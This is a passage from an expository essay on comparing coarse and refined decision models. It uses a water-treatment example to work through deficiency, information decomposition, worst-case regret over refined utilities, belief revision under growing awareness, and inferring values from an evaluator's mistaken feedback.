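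Another remedy is to fix the probabilities of the states, so that rare errors count for less. Banerjee and colleagues define a weighted deficiency that replaces the worst state with an average over states, and total variation with KL divergence. When clarity is used to imitate toxicity, the weighted deficiency equals the average uncertainty about toxicity that remains once clarity is known. If half of all water is toxic regardless of clarity, the weighted deficiency is 1 bit. It shrinks as toxic water becomes rarer, however deadly that water is. The weights also depend on which treatments the household has been using, as the averaged utilities did.

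#### Information without dynamics

Deficiency compares what people can learn about a fixed state, but the householder changes the water's state by treating it. A four-state model could draw every distinction that the true model draws and still wrongly predict that the additive will make the water safe. The deficiency would be 0 in both directions, but anyone who planned with that model could end up drinking toxic water.

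Extensions to decisions over time cover only part of this gap. Greenshtein's *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* (1996) generalises the theory to observations that arrive in sequence, but only for a deficiency of 0. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) describes a result for processes with a hidden state, based on Blackwell's order. The result allows an agent's actions to affect what it observes, but assumes that every action has the same transition probabilities. Filtering the water and adding a toxic chemical to it violate that assumption.

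#### Whose states?

The most serious difficulty in comparing a person with a machine is that both must refer to the same underlying states. The table used four fine-grained states, but neither a householder who thinks only of clarity nor a machine that detects only toxicity distinguishes all four.

The result changes if one party's own states serve as the underlying ones. Suppose these states are just clear and cloudy, and the first household uses the filter and the additive equally often. Then 53% of its clear water and 33% of its cloudy water is toxic. The householder, who can see the clarity, can imitate the toxicity report by answering "toxic" with those probabilities, so the deficiency is exactly 0. In the other direction the deficiency is about 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a source with no information.

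When the householder's states are the underlying ones, therefore, toxicity looks like a poor clue to clarity and seems to add nothing of its own. Clarity would look equally redundant if the underlying states were safe and toxic. Deficiency doesn't require a utility over the fine states, but someone must still supply those states, including the distinction that one party lacks.

Finding the best imitation can also be hard. With a finite number of states and reports, it is a linear programming problem, but Mariucci notes that explicit calculations for statistical models are rare. According to *Le Cam Distortion* (2025), researchers in practice search a limited family of rules and estimate the distance with a proxy, so their guarantees hold only if the family contains the best rule and the estimate converges. A proof that a good rule exists does not provide one that someone can run, so *Approximate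 Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (2025) requires such a rule, together with a bound on its error.

### Unique and complementary information

If two models cross-cut, it is natural to ask what people would gain by combining them. Two deficiencies do not answer this. Research on partial information decomposition tries to, by dividing up the information that two sources Y and Z give about a target S. Here I(S; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about S from seeing Y, measured in bits:

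I(S; Y) = unique to Y + shared

I(S; Z) = unique to Z + shared

I(S; Y and Z) = unique to Y + unique to Z + shared + complementary

Complementary information, or synergy, is available only to someone who sees both sources. Banerjee and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to decide when unique information is present. Y has some exactly when Z cannot imitate Y, or equivalently when Y is more useful than Z in some decision problem. They measure the amount with their weighted deficiency. If the four water states are equally likely, their formulas give the following amounts in bits:

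| Target | Unique to clarity | Unique to toxicity | Shared | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the water is both clear and safe | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Whether exactly one of "clear" and "safe" is true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The target in the second row is whether water is both clear and safe. If it is both, it is certainly clear. If it is not, it is clear with probability 1/3. The same two figures apply to being safe. For this target, one can therefore imitate either source by relabeling the other, so neither has unique information. Together, they still settle whether the water is both clear and safe, which neither settles alone. Two models can thus cross-cut on the full set of states but be interchangeable for a particular purpose when each is used alone.

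Researchers disagree about how to measure the shared part. Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order*, defines it as the most information that a source can carry while every given source can still imitate it. Kolchinsky tests this definition on a target with two independent features and two sources that each observe a different one with noise. The sources should share nothing, as with clarity and toxicity in the first row. Four of five rival measures give a positive amount, including one that takes the smaller of the two sources' information. The fifth gives 0 here but a positive amount when a third source is added, although adding a source should never increase what all of them share. Kolchinsky's measure gives 0 in both cases.

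#### Choosing a source or combining two

Wang considers someone who has two sources, learns what the decision problem is, and then chooses only one to consult. Suppose another service tosses a coin and reveals either the clarity or the toxicity of the water, saying which. In the bet on toxicity, this service wins 75% of the time, compared with 100% for the toxicity source and 50% for the clarity source. In a bet on clarity, the service still wins 75% of the time, but the percentages for the two sources are reversed. Neither source beats the service in both bets, but someone free to choose between them does at least as well as the service in every decision problem.

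Wang proves that two sources can cover a benchmark for all purposes only if some fixed lottery between them, with the chosen source disclosed, can imitate the benchmark. No such lottery can imitate full information about the water, because every lottery between the two reports has a deficiency of at least 1/2, the same as clarity alone. Seeing both reports at once reduces the deficiency to 0.

#### What the extra information is worth

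Bits do not measure stakes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, start from a stated payoff instead. Let R(V) be the best expected payoff for someone who sees V and uses it optimally. The value of adding V to what is already in an agent's decisions D is

R(D and V) − R(D)

The agent can be a person or a machine, so one can calculate the value in both directions. The method infers what the agent knows from its decisions, assuming that any information the agent uses will show up as variation in those decisions.

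Suppose the four states are equally likely and the householder can drink either a glass of tap water or a bottle of water with a utility of 0.4. The refined utility from earlier assigns 1 to clear-safe tap water, 0 to cloudy-safe, −1 to clear-toxic and −2 to cloudy-toxic.

| Information | Best plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always the bottle | 0.40 |
| Clarity | Always the bottle | 0.40 |
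| Toxicity | Tap water if safe | 0.45 |
| Both | Tap water if clear and safe | 0.55 |

When the householder judges by clarity alone, they drink the tap water if it is clear and open the bottle if it is not, so their decisions reveal whether the water is clear. Adding the machine's information to these decisions is worth 0.15. Adding the householder's information to the machine's is worth 0.10, even though clarity has no value by itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about AI assistance, where what matters is usually the joint value of the human's and the AI's information.

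These figures assume that people make the best possible use of what they are given. In a crowdsourced experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more over working alone when the AI model helping them had more complementary information. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

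The payoff in the table already includes the value of avoiding toxic water. With the householder's original utility of 1 for clear water and 0 for cloudy, knowing the clarity gives an expected payoff of 0.7, and also knowing the toxicity doesn't change it. For cases where the payoff is uncertain, Guo and colleagues examine all proper scoring rules, which reward honest probability forecasts. This covers all such rules for forecasts of clarity, but someone still has to think of forecasting toxicity.

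## Testing a coarse model against every refinement of its values

The pulled-back utility is a single guess about what the householder would want after learning about toxicity. Deficiency requires no such guess, but it has to cover every bounded decision problem, including many that nobody faces. A middle course is to keep the values the householder puts on clear and cloudy water and let everything else vary. This means calculating the regret of each treatment under every refined utility that agrees with the coarse one, then taking the worst result.

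### Agreement on average

The pulled-back utility gives every kind of clear water the value of clear water. A weaker requirement is that the values match on average, which is how desirability works in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker attach both probability and desirability to propositions, which can be about anything the agent can meaningfully entertain. "The water is clear" has a desirability, and so does "the water is clear and toxic". The desirability of the broader proposition is the average over its finer cases, weighted by how likely each one is. For a coarse state s̄, this gives

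U(s̄) = Σ_{s in s̄} β(s | s̄) · u(s)

where u is a refined utility and β(s | s̄) is the believed probability of the fine state s, given that the water is in the coarse state s̄. With a belief that 1% of clear water and 1% of cloudy water is toxic, the conditions are

0.99 · u(clear-safe) + 0.01 · u(clear-toxic) = 1

0.99 · u(cloudy-safe) + 0.01 · u(cloudy-toxic) = 0

The pulled-back utility meets these conditions under any belief. The refined utility that subtracts 2 for toxicity does not quite meet them, because its averages are 0.98 and −0.02. Adding 0.02 to all four of its values fixes this without changing any regret, so the family includes a utility that gives the additive a regret of 1.9.

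The householder's model cannot represent a belief about toxicity, so the 1% has to come from somewhere else. It could be the machine's estimate, or the belief the householder would form on first hearing of toxic water.

### Savage's small worlds

In Leonard Savage's decision theory, from the 1950s, a state is something outside the agent's control, a consequence is something the agent cares about, and an action assigns a consequence to each state. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that Savage designed the theory for a "grand world", where the description of each consequence includes everything that matters to the agent. People face "small worlds" with coarser descriptions. Savage thought the theory still applied to a small world if the agent's choice did not affect the probabilities of the states and the desirability of each consequence did not depend on how it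 came about.

These conditions are easy to violate. Bradley considers someone who decides whether to buy health insurance by comparing expected incomes. A given income may be worth more to a sick person because they have to pay for help, or less because they enjoy it less. Being insured may also make people take less care of their health, so the choice affects the probability of getting sick. One can describe the problem in more detail until both conditions hold, but that could mean listing everything from the support of friends to the services the state provides.

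In the water supply, the consequence "clear water" is not equally desirable however it comes about, because clear water from the additive is always toxic. Jeffrey's theory allows for this. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ_i P_a(S_i) · U(a, S_i)

where P_a(S_i) is the probability of state S_i if the agent takes action a, and U(a, S_i) may depend on the action as well as the state. Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits Jeffrey with a neat solution to the problem of small worlds. It is a solution for someone who can judge "clear water from the additive" separately from "clear water from the filter". The householder sees no difference between the two and gives both a value of 1.

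The averaging rule does show when this is harmless. The value of an action under a refined utility u is

Σ_s̄ p(s̄ | a) · Σ_{s in s̄} p(s | s̄, a) · u(s)

If an action leaves the mix of fine states within each coarse state the same as the mix assumed in the householder's values, then p(s | s̄, a) = β(s | s̄) and the inner sum is U(s̄), so the action has its coarse value under every utility in the family. If this holds for all the actions, the best choice in the coarse model has no regret under any of these utilities. For instance, if 1% of the clear water and 1% of the cloudy water from each treatment were toxic, the additive would be better by 0.1 however bad toxic water was. Regret becomes possible when an action changes the mix, as the additive does by raising the toxic share from 1% to 100%.

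### The worst regret of each treatment

Suppose every refined utility must lie between −2 and 2. Once we choose values for the two toxic states, the averaging conditions fix the values of the two safe states. The table shows the two extremes and the pulled-back utility.

| | Toxic water as bad as possible | Pulled-back utility | Toxic water as good as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-toxic | −2 | 1 | 2 |
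| Cloudy-toxic | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear-safe | 1.03 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Cloudy-safe | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Value of the filter | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Value of the additive | −2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Regret of the filter | 0 | 0.1 | 1.21 |
| Regret of the additive | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two treatments changes steadily with each utility, so the worst cases are at the extremes of the utilities' ranges. The worst regret is 2.83 for the additive and 1.21 for the filter, so someone minimizing worst-case regret would choose the filter, reversing the choice made with the coarse model.

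The householder's values narrow the filter's value to between 0.79 and 0.83, because the filter produces only safe water, which makes up 99% of each coarse state under the stated belief. They barely constrain the additive's value, which can be anything from −2 to 2.

This test is less strict than requiring a model to evaluate everything correctly, because worst regret depends only on whether the model leads to a good choice. To give the right expected value for every utility in the family, a four-state model would need every probability to be right, for the same reason that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks to the true model as functions are added.

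### How the result depends on the bounds and the belief

Let the bounds be −L and H, and let q be the believed share of toxic water in each coarse state. As long as the values of safe water stay within the bounds, the worst regrets are

additive: (L + 0.8) / (1 − q)

filter: (H − 0.8) / (1 − q)

The belief q scales both figures by the same factor, so within this range it doesn't affect the choice. The filter has the smaller worst regret whenever its value, 0.8, is above the midpoint of what the additive could be worth, (H − L)/2.

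| Bounds | Believed share of toxic water | Additive's worst regret | Filter's worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1% | 2.83 | 1.21 |
| −2 to 2 | 10% | 3.11 | 1.33 |
| −2 to 2 | 25% | 3.73 | 1.60 |
| −2 to 2 | 50% | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| −10 to 2 | 1% | 10.91 | 1.21 |
| −10 to 10 | 1% | 10.91 | 9.29 |
| −2 to 5 | 1% | 2.83 | 4.24 |

At 50%, the formula for the additive no longer applies. If half of all clear water is toxic and clear water is worth 1 on average, clear-toxic water can be worth less than 0 only if clear-safe water is worth more than 2. The householder's values then do limit how bad toxic water can be, and the additive has the smaller worst regret at beliefs of about 47% or higher.

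The last row shows a more serious weakness. With an upper bound of 5, the rule selects the additive because the bound allows toxic water to be very good. Nobody would take that possibility seriously, but the calculation doesn't use the meaning of "toxic". If the additive supplied healthy minerals instead of poison, the numbers would be the same, and with bounds of −2 and 2 the rule would reject it. The test detects options that lead mostly to cases the householder has hardly considered.

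The test also tolerates small departures. If only 5% of the additive's water were toxic, the additive's worst regret would be 0.05 and the filter's 0.16, so the coarse choice would stand. With bounds of −2 and 2, the choice stands until the toxic share reaches about 11%.

Another oddity appears if the householder can choose by lottery. Using the additive with probability 0.3 and the filter with probability 0.7 reduces the worst expected regret to 0.85, lower than either treatment alone. Minimising worst expected regret would then mean poisoning the water with probability 0.3. This is a reasonable hedge between two unknowns, but a bad idea for a householder who knows that poison is harmful.

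### Whether old attitudes constrain new ones

The averaging rule assumes that clear water is still worth 1 to the householder after they learn that some of it is toxic. This assumption needs justification. The literature on "growing awareness" covers a related question about belief.

Awareness can grow by refinement, which splits a possibility someone already had in mind, or by expansion, which adds a new one. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives the example of someone wondering what the local cinema is showing. They refine their possibilities if they realise that a French film can be in easy or difficult French, and expand them if they realise that the film could be a drama, when they had thought only of thrillers and comedies. Learning that clear water can be toxic is a refinement.

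The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for both cases in 2013, which they called Reverse Bayesianism. In Steele and Stefánsson's formulation, if A and B are two basic possibilities that exclude each other, then their relative probability should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P is the person's belief before awareness grows and P⁺ is the belief afterwards. If the householder thought clear water was four times as likely as cloudy water, they should still think so after hearing about toxicity. Bradley later endorsed a rule of this kind, arguing that a new possibility should not change a person's existing comparisons.

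Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. Their cinema-goer realises that films differ in how difficult their language is, and thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably shows films in easy language. Because the cinema-goer associates easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before. In another example, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house and suspects an affair. Another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party, and the person's suspicion weakens as soon as they hear this explanation.

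A defender could reply that the cinema-goer should have drawn the conclusion earlier and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the inference needed the idea of language difficulty, which the person did not have. Another possible reply is that the person's awareness first grows, leaving the ratios unchanged, and the person then learns something. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial because nothing happens to prompt the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, defends a different two-stage division, in which the person first revises which possibilities they recognise and then extends their beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that Reverse Bayesianism is a proposal about the second stage, and that one cannot state it properly without a theory of the first.

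Schipper (2025) shows that Reverse Bayesianism can appear to fail even for someone who applies it. The person has several candidate beliefs and acts on the one they trust most. When they become aware of something new, they update all the candidates by Reverse Bayesianism, and may then trust a different one most. A slight lack of confidence in the original belief is enough for this.

Even if Reverse Bayesianism is correct, it preserves the ratio of clear to cloudy water but does not give the share of clear water that is toxic, which the averaging rule also needs. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that Karni and Vierø's model does not fully determine the new probabilities, and add an assumption to restrict them.

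#### Expecting to learn something

People often expect to become aware of new things without knowing what those things will be. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for this situation called Awareness Reflection. Under this principle, your present belief in a proposition should equal the belief you expect to have in it once you are more aware. The principle applies only if nothing else, such as a loss of rationality, happens in the meantime.

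They argue that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who violated the principle. Suppose your confidence in A is 0.6 on the assumption that it will later be 0.4. If you were certain that it would later be 0.4, the bookmaker could sell you a bet on A for 0.6 now and buy it back for 0.4 then. If you thought there was only an even chance of this, the bookmaker could add two side bets that you also consider fair, and you would lose 0.1 whatever happened.

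Awareness Reflection is weaker than Reverse Bayesianism. You might now give sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each, and think you are equally likely to end up with 0.6 and 0.2 or with 0.2 and 0.6. This satisfies Awareness Reflection because the averages equal your current probabilities, but it violates Reverse Bayesianism because you are certain that the ratio of sun to cloud will change.

*Beyond Uncertainty* takes people's basic values as given but extends the principle to preferences. If you predict that greater awareness alone would reverse your preference between two actions, you arguably have a reason to reverse it now. The householder cannot make such a prediction about toxicity, but a machine with the fine model could make it for them and would have a reason to recommend the filter. If the householder thought the additive equally likely to turn out to be worth −0.1 or 1.9, its expected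 value would still be 0.9, and their preference for it would satisfy the principle.

#### What exactly should stay the same?

There are several things one could hold fixed when the householder learns about toxicity, and they give different families of utilities.

The averaging rule keeps the average value of clear water at 1, including the toxic cases. But the householder was presumably picturing safe water when assigning that value. So one could instead fix clear-safe at 1 and cloudy-safe at 0, and leave the toxic states free. With bounds of −2 and 2, the worst regrets are 2.8 for the additive and 1.2 for the filter. The two readings hardly differ at a belief of 1%, but at 25% the additive's worst regret under the averaging rule is 3.73.

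One could also require refinements to preserve the householder's preference for the additive. This would exclude every utility that favours the filter, so the additive's worst regret would be 0 again, but the test would be circular.

A weaker requirement is that incomplete preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could complete them without breaking any rule of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in holding this view. The householder's values for clear and cloudy meet this requirement, since every utility in the family extends them, but the requirement doesn't favour any one of these extensions.

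### Inferring values from mistaken feedback

Feedback might settle some of what the householder's stated values leave open. Lang and Forré work out how much a machine can learn from scores given by a person who misjudges what they see. They assume the machine knows which features the person believes are present, but not how much the person likes each one.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reviews code, and four features matter: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees programs A to D but misses a vulnerability in D. The feature strengths below are Lang and Forré's. For the scores, suppose the features are worth −5, −2, 1 and 3 to the evaluator, respectively.

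| Program | Vulnerability the evaluator believes is there | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (in fact 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

From the scores for A to D, the machine can work out that validity is worth 3, a syntax error −2 and simplicity 1. It learns nothing about the value of vulnerabilities, because the evaluator never believes that one is present. A utility that rewards vulnerabilities fits these scores as well as the true one does. A machine that assumed the evaluator had noticed the flaw in D would wrongly conclude that a vulnerability is worth 0.

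Adding program E, whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice, solves the problem. E differs from what the evaluator saw in D only by the vulnerability, so the vulnerability must be worth −2 − 3 = −5. The evaluator is still wrong about D, but the error no longer matters because the machine can correct for it.

#### When the ambiguity disappears

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback determines the worth of every trajectory. A sufficient condition is that the true features of each trajectory ξ are a weighted sum of the features the person believes they see in the observations o:

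λ(ξ) = Σ_o Z(ξ, o) · ε(o)

The trajectory's worth is then the sum of the person's scores with the same weights Z, which may be negative. For example, a valid program with a vulnerability and a syntax error has the features of E plus A minus what the person saw in D, so its worth is −2 + 1 − 3 = −4. In practice, the condition means that the person must recognise every important kind of fault at least once, but not every time.

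The condition is also necessary if the machine knows nothing in advance about the person's values. Advance knowledge can take the place of observations. In an example about children's stories, Lang and Forré assume the machine already knows that any child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons to the same degree. The machine can then infer how much a child likes scariness from the feedback on moral lessons, even if the child has never heard a scary story.

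#### Letting the machine's model stand in for the person's

A machine will rarely have an exact list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask when another belief model can replace the true one. A model covers the person's model if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the person's model allows. This holds whenever a linear translation of features and beliefs exists, even if nobody has written it down. If the covering model is complete, any values in it that fit the feedback give every trajectory its true worth. However, a covering model may leave more ambiguity than the person's own model.

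One example uses a grid of four squares with a hand and a button. The person wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. They watch from below, so they can't distinguish the scene from its mirror image, but the machine's model can. If the machine can give the two scenes different values, it could reward pressing in one and penalise it in the other, and the effects would cancel in the person's feedback. If it must give mirrored and rotated scenes the same value, the ambiguity disappears.

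That assumption restricts the machine to utilities pulled back along a coarsening map that ignores orientation. This is harmless here because Lang and Forré stipulate that the person doesn't care about orientation. The same method would give a bad result for the water supply. If clarity is the householder's only feature, a machine that represents clarity and toxicity covers the householder's model with a translation that drops toxicity. If the machine's model is also complete, the only value of toxicity consistent with the feedback is 0.

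The framework registers the loss only if toxicity is already on the householder's list of features, as vulnerability is on the evaluator's. Its most important assumption is that there is a true list of features, that the person's values are a fixed sum over it, and that the person is mistaken only about where the features are present. Lang and Forré acknowledge that the mathematics does not single out one list. A trivial model with the single feature "goodness" always fits both the person's values and their feedback, but nobody could specify it without already knowing those values.

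They also assume that the person can give exact scores. Comparisons between observations determine the scores only up to a constant, and this unknown constant can distort the inferred values if total feature strength varies between observations.

For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. To represent a person's beliefs, one could prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a person's answers, but it is unclear whether its internal representations then leave out what the person would miss.

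### Narrowing the family

The most direct way to narrow the family of refined utilities is to explain the distinction to the householder and ask how much it matters. Even a partial answer helps. If the householder says only that toxic water is never better than equally clear safe water, the filter's worst regret falls from 1.21 to 0.1, while the additive's remains 2.83. If toxicity lowers utility by the same amount in clear and cloudy water, one question would settle the choice: would you give up a tenth of the difference in value between clear and cloudy water to have safe water?

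A detailed model may contain far more distinctions than anyone has time to hear about, but Bradley's advice on describing decisions can be used to order them. One feature is more relevant than another if the values of the options are more sensitive to it, and a good description includes the relevant features that the person is able to judge. Changing the utility of clear-toxic water by 1 shifts the comparison between the treatments by 0.91, while the same change for cloudy-toxic water shifts it by 0.10, so the householder should hear about clear-toxic water first. A machine can calculate this before it knows the householder's answer. However, explaining a distinction may change the householder's values as well as reveal them. Schipper suggests that dropping one's earlier beliefs may be appropriate after a transformative experience, and an explanation that changed the householder that much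 would also give reason to doubt the values the test had held fixed.

Bounds on utility are easier to specify but hard to justify. The unit here is the difference in utility between clear and cloudy water, so a lower bound of −2 means that no hidden property could make water worse than cloudy by more than twice that difference. This is plausible for a slight taste but absurd for a lethal poison, so one can defend a bound only by knowing roughly what kind of property it covers.

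The person's existing values can supply some of that knowledge, but de Font-Reaulx argues that a machine must then record why someone values an outcome as well as how much. A utility function records only how much, so a machine that relies on one may see a person get vaccinated and conclude that they find vaccination rewarding in itself. In the version of the water supply example where toxic water causes sickness, the householder's existing values favour the filter by 2.06. Only the value of toxicity in itself remains to be bounded, and even with a generous upper bound of 2, choosing the filter would carry no regret.

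The remaining option is to put a probability distribution over the refined utilities and choose the treatment with the highest expected value. Because expected value is linear in the utilities, only the average of the distribution affects the choice. If the utility of each toxic state is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, its average is 0, and the filter is better by 0.81. If the distribution is centred on the pulled-back utility, the additive is better by 0.1, however wide the distribution is. Centring it there amounts to using the pulled-back utility alone, even though it looks neutral.

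A better average could use the preferences of people who already know about toxicity, since these are evidence of what the householder would think. De Font-Reaulx notes that this kind of statistical prediction works well for recommending music. It is less reliable for values that depend on personal circumstances, and there is no data for it when an outcome has no precedent.
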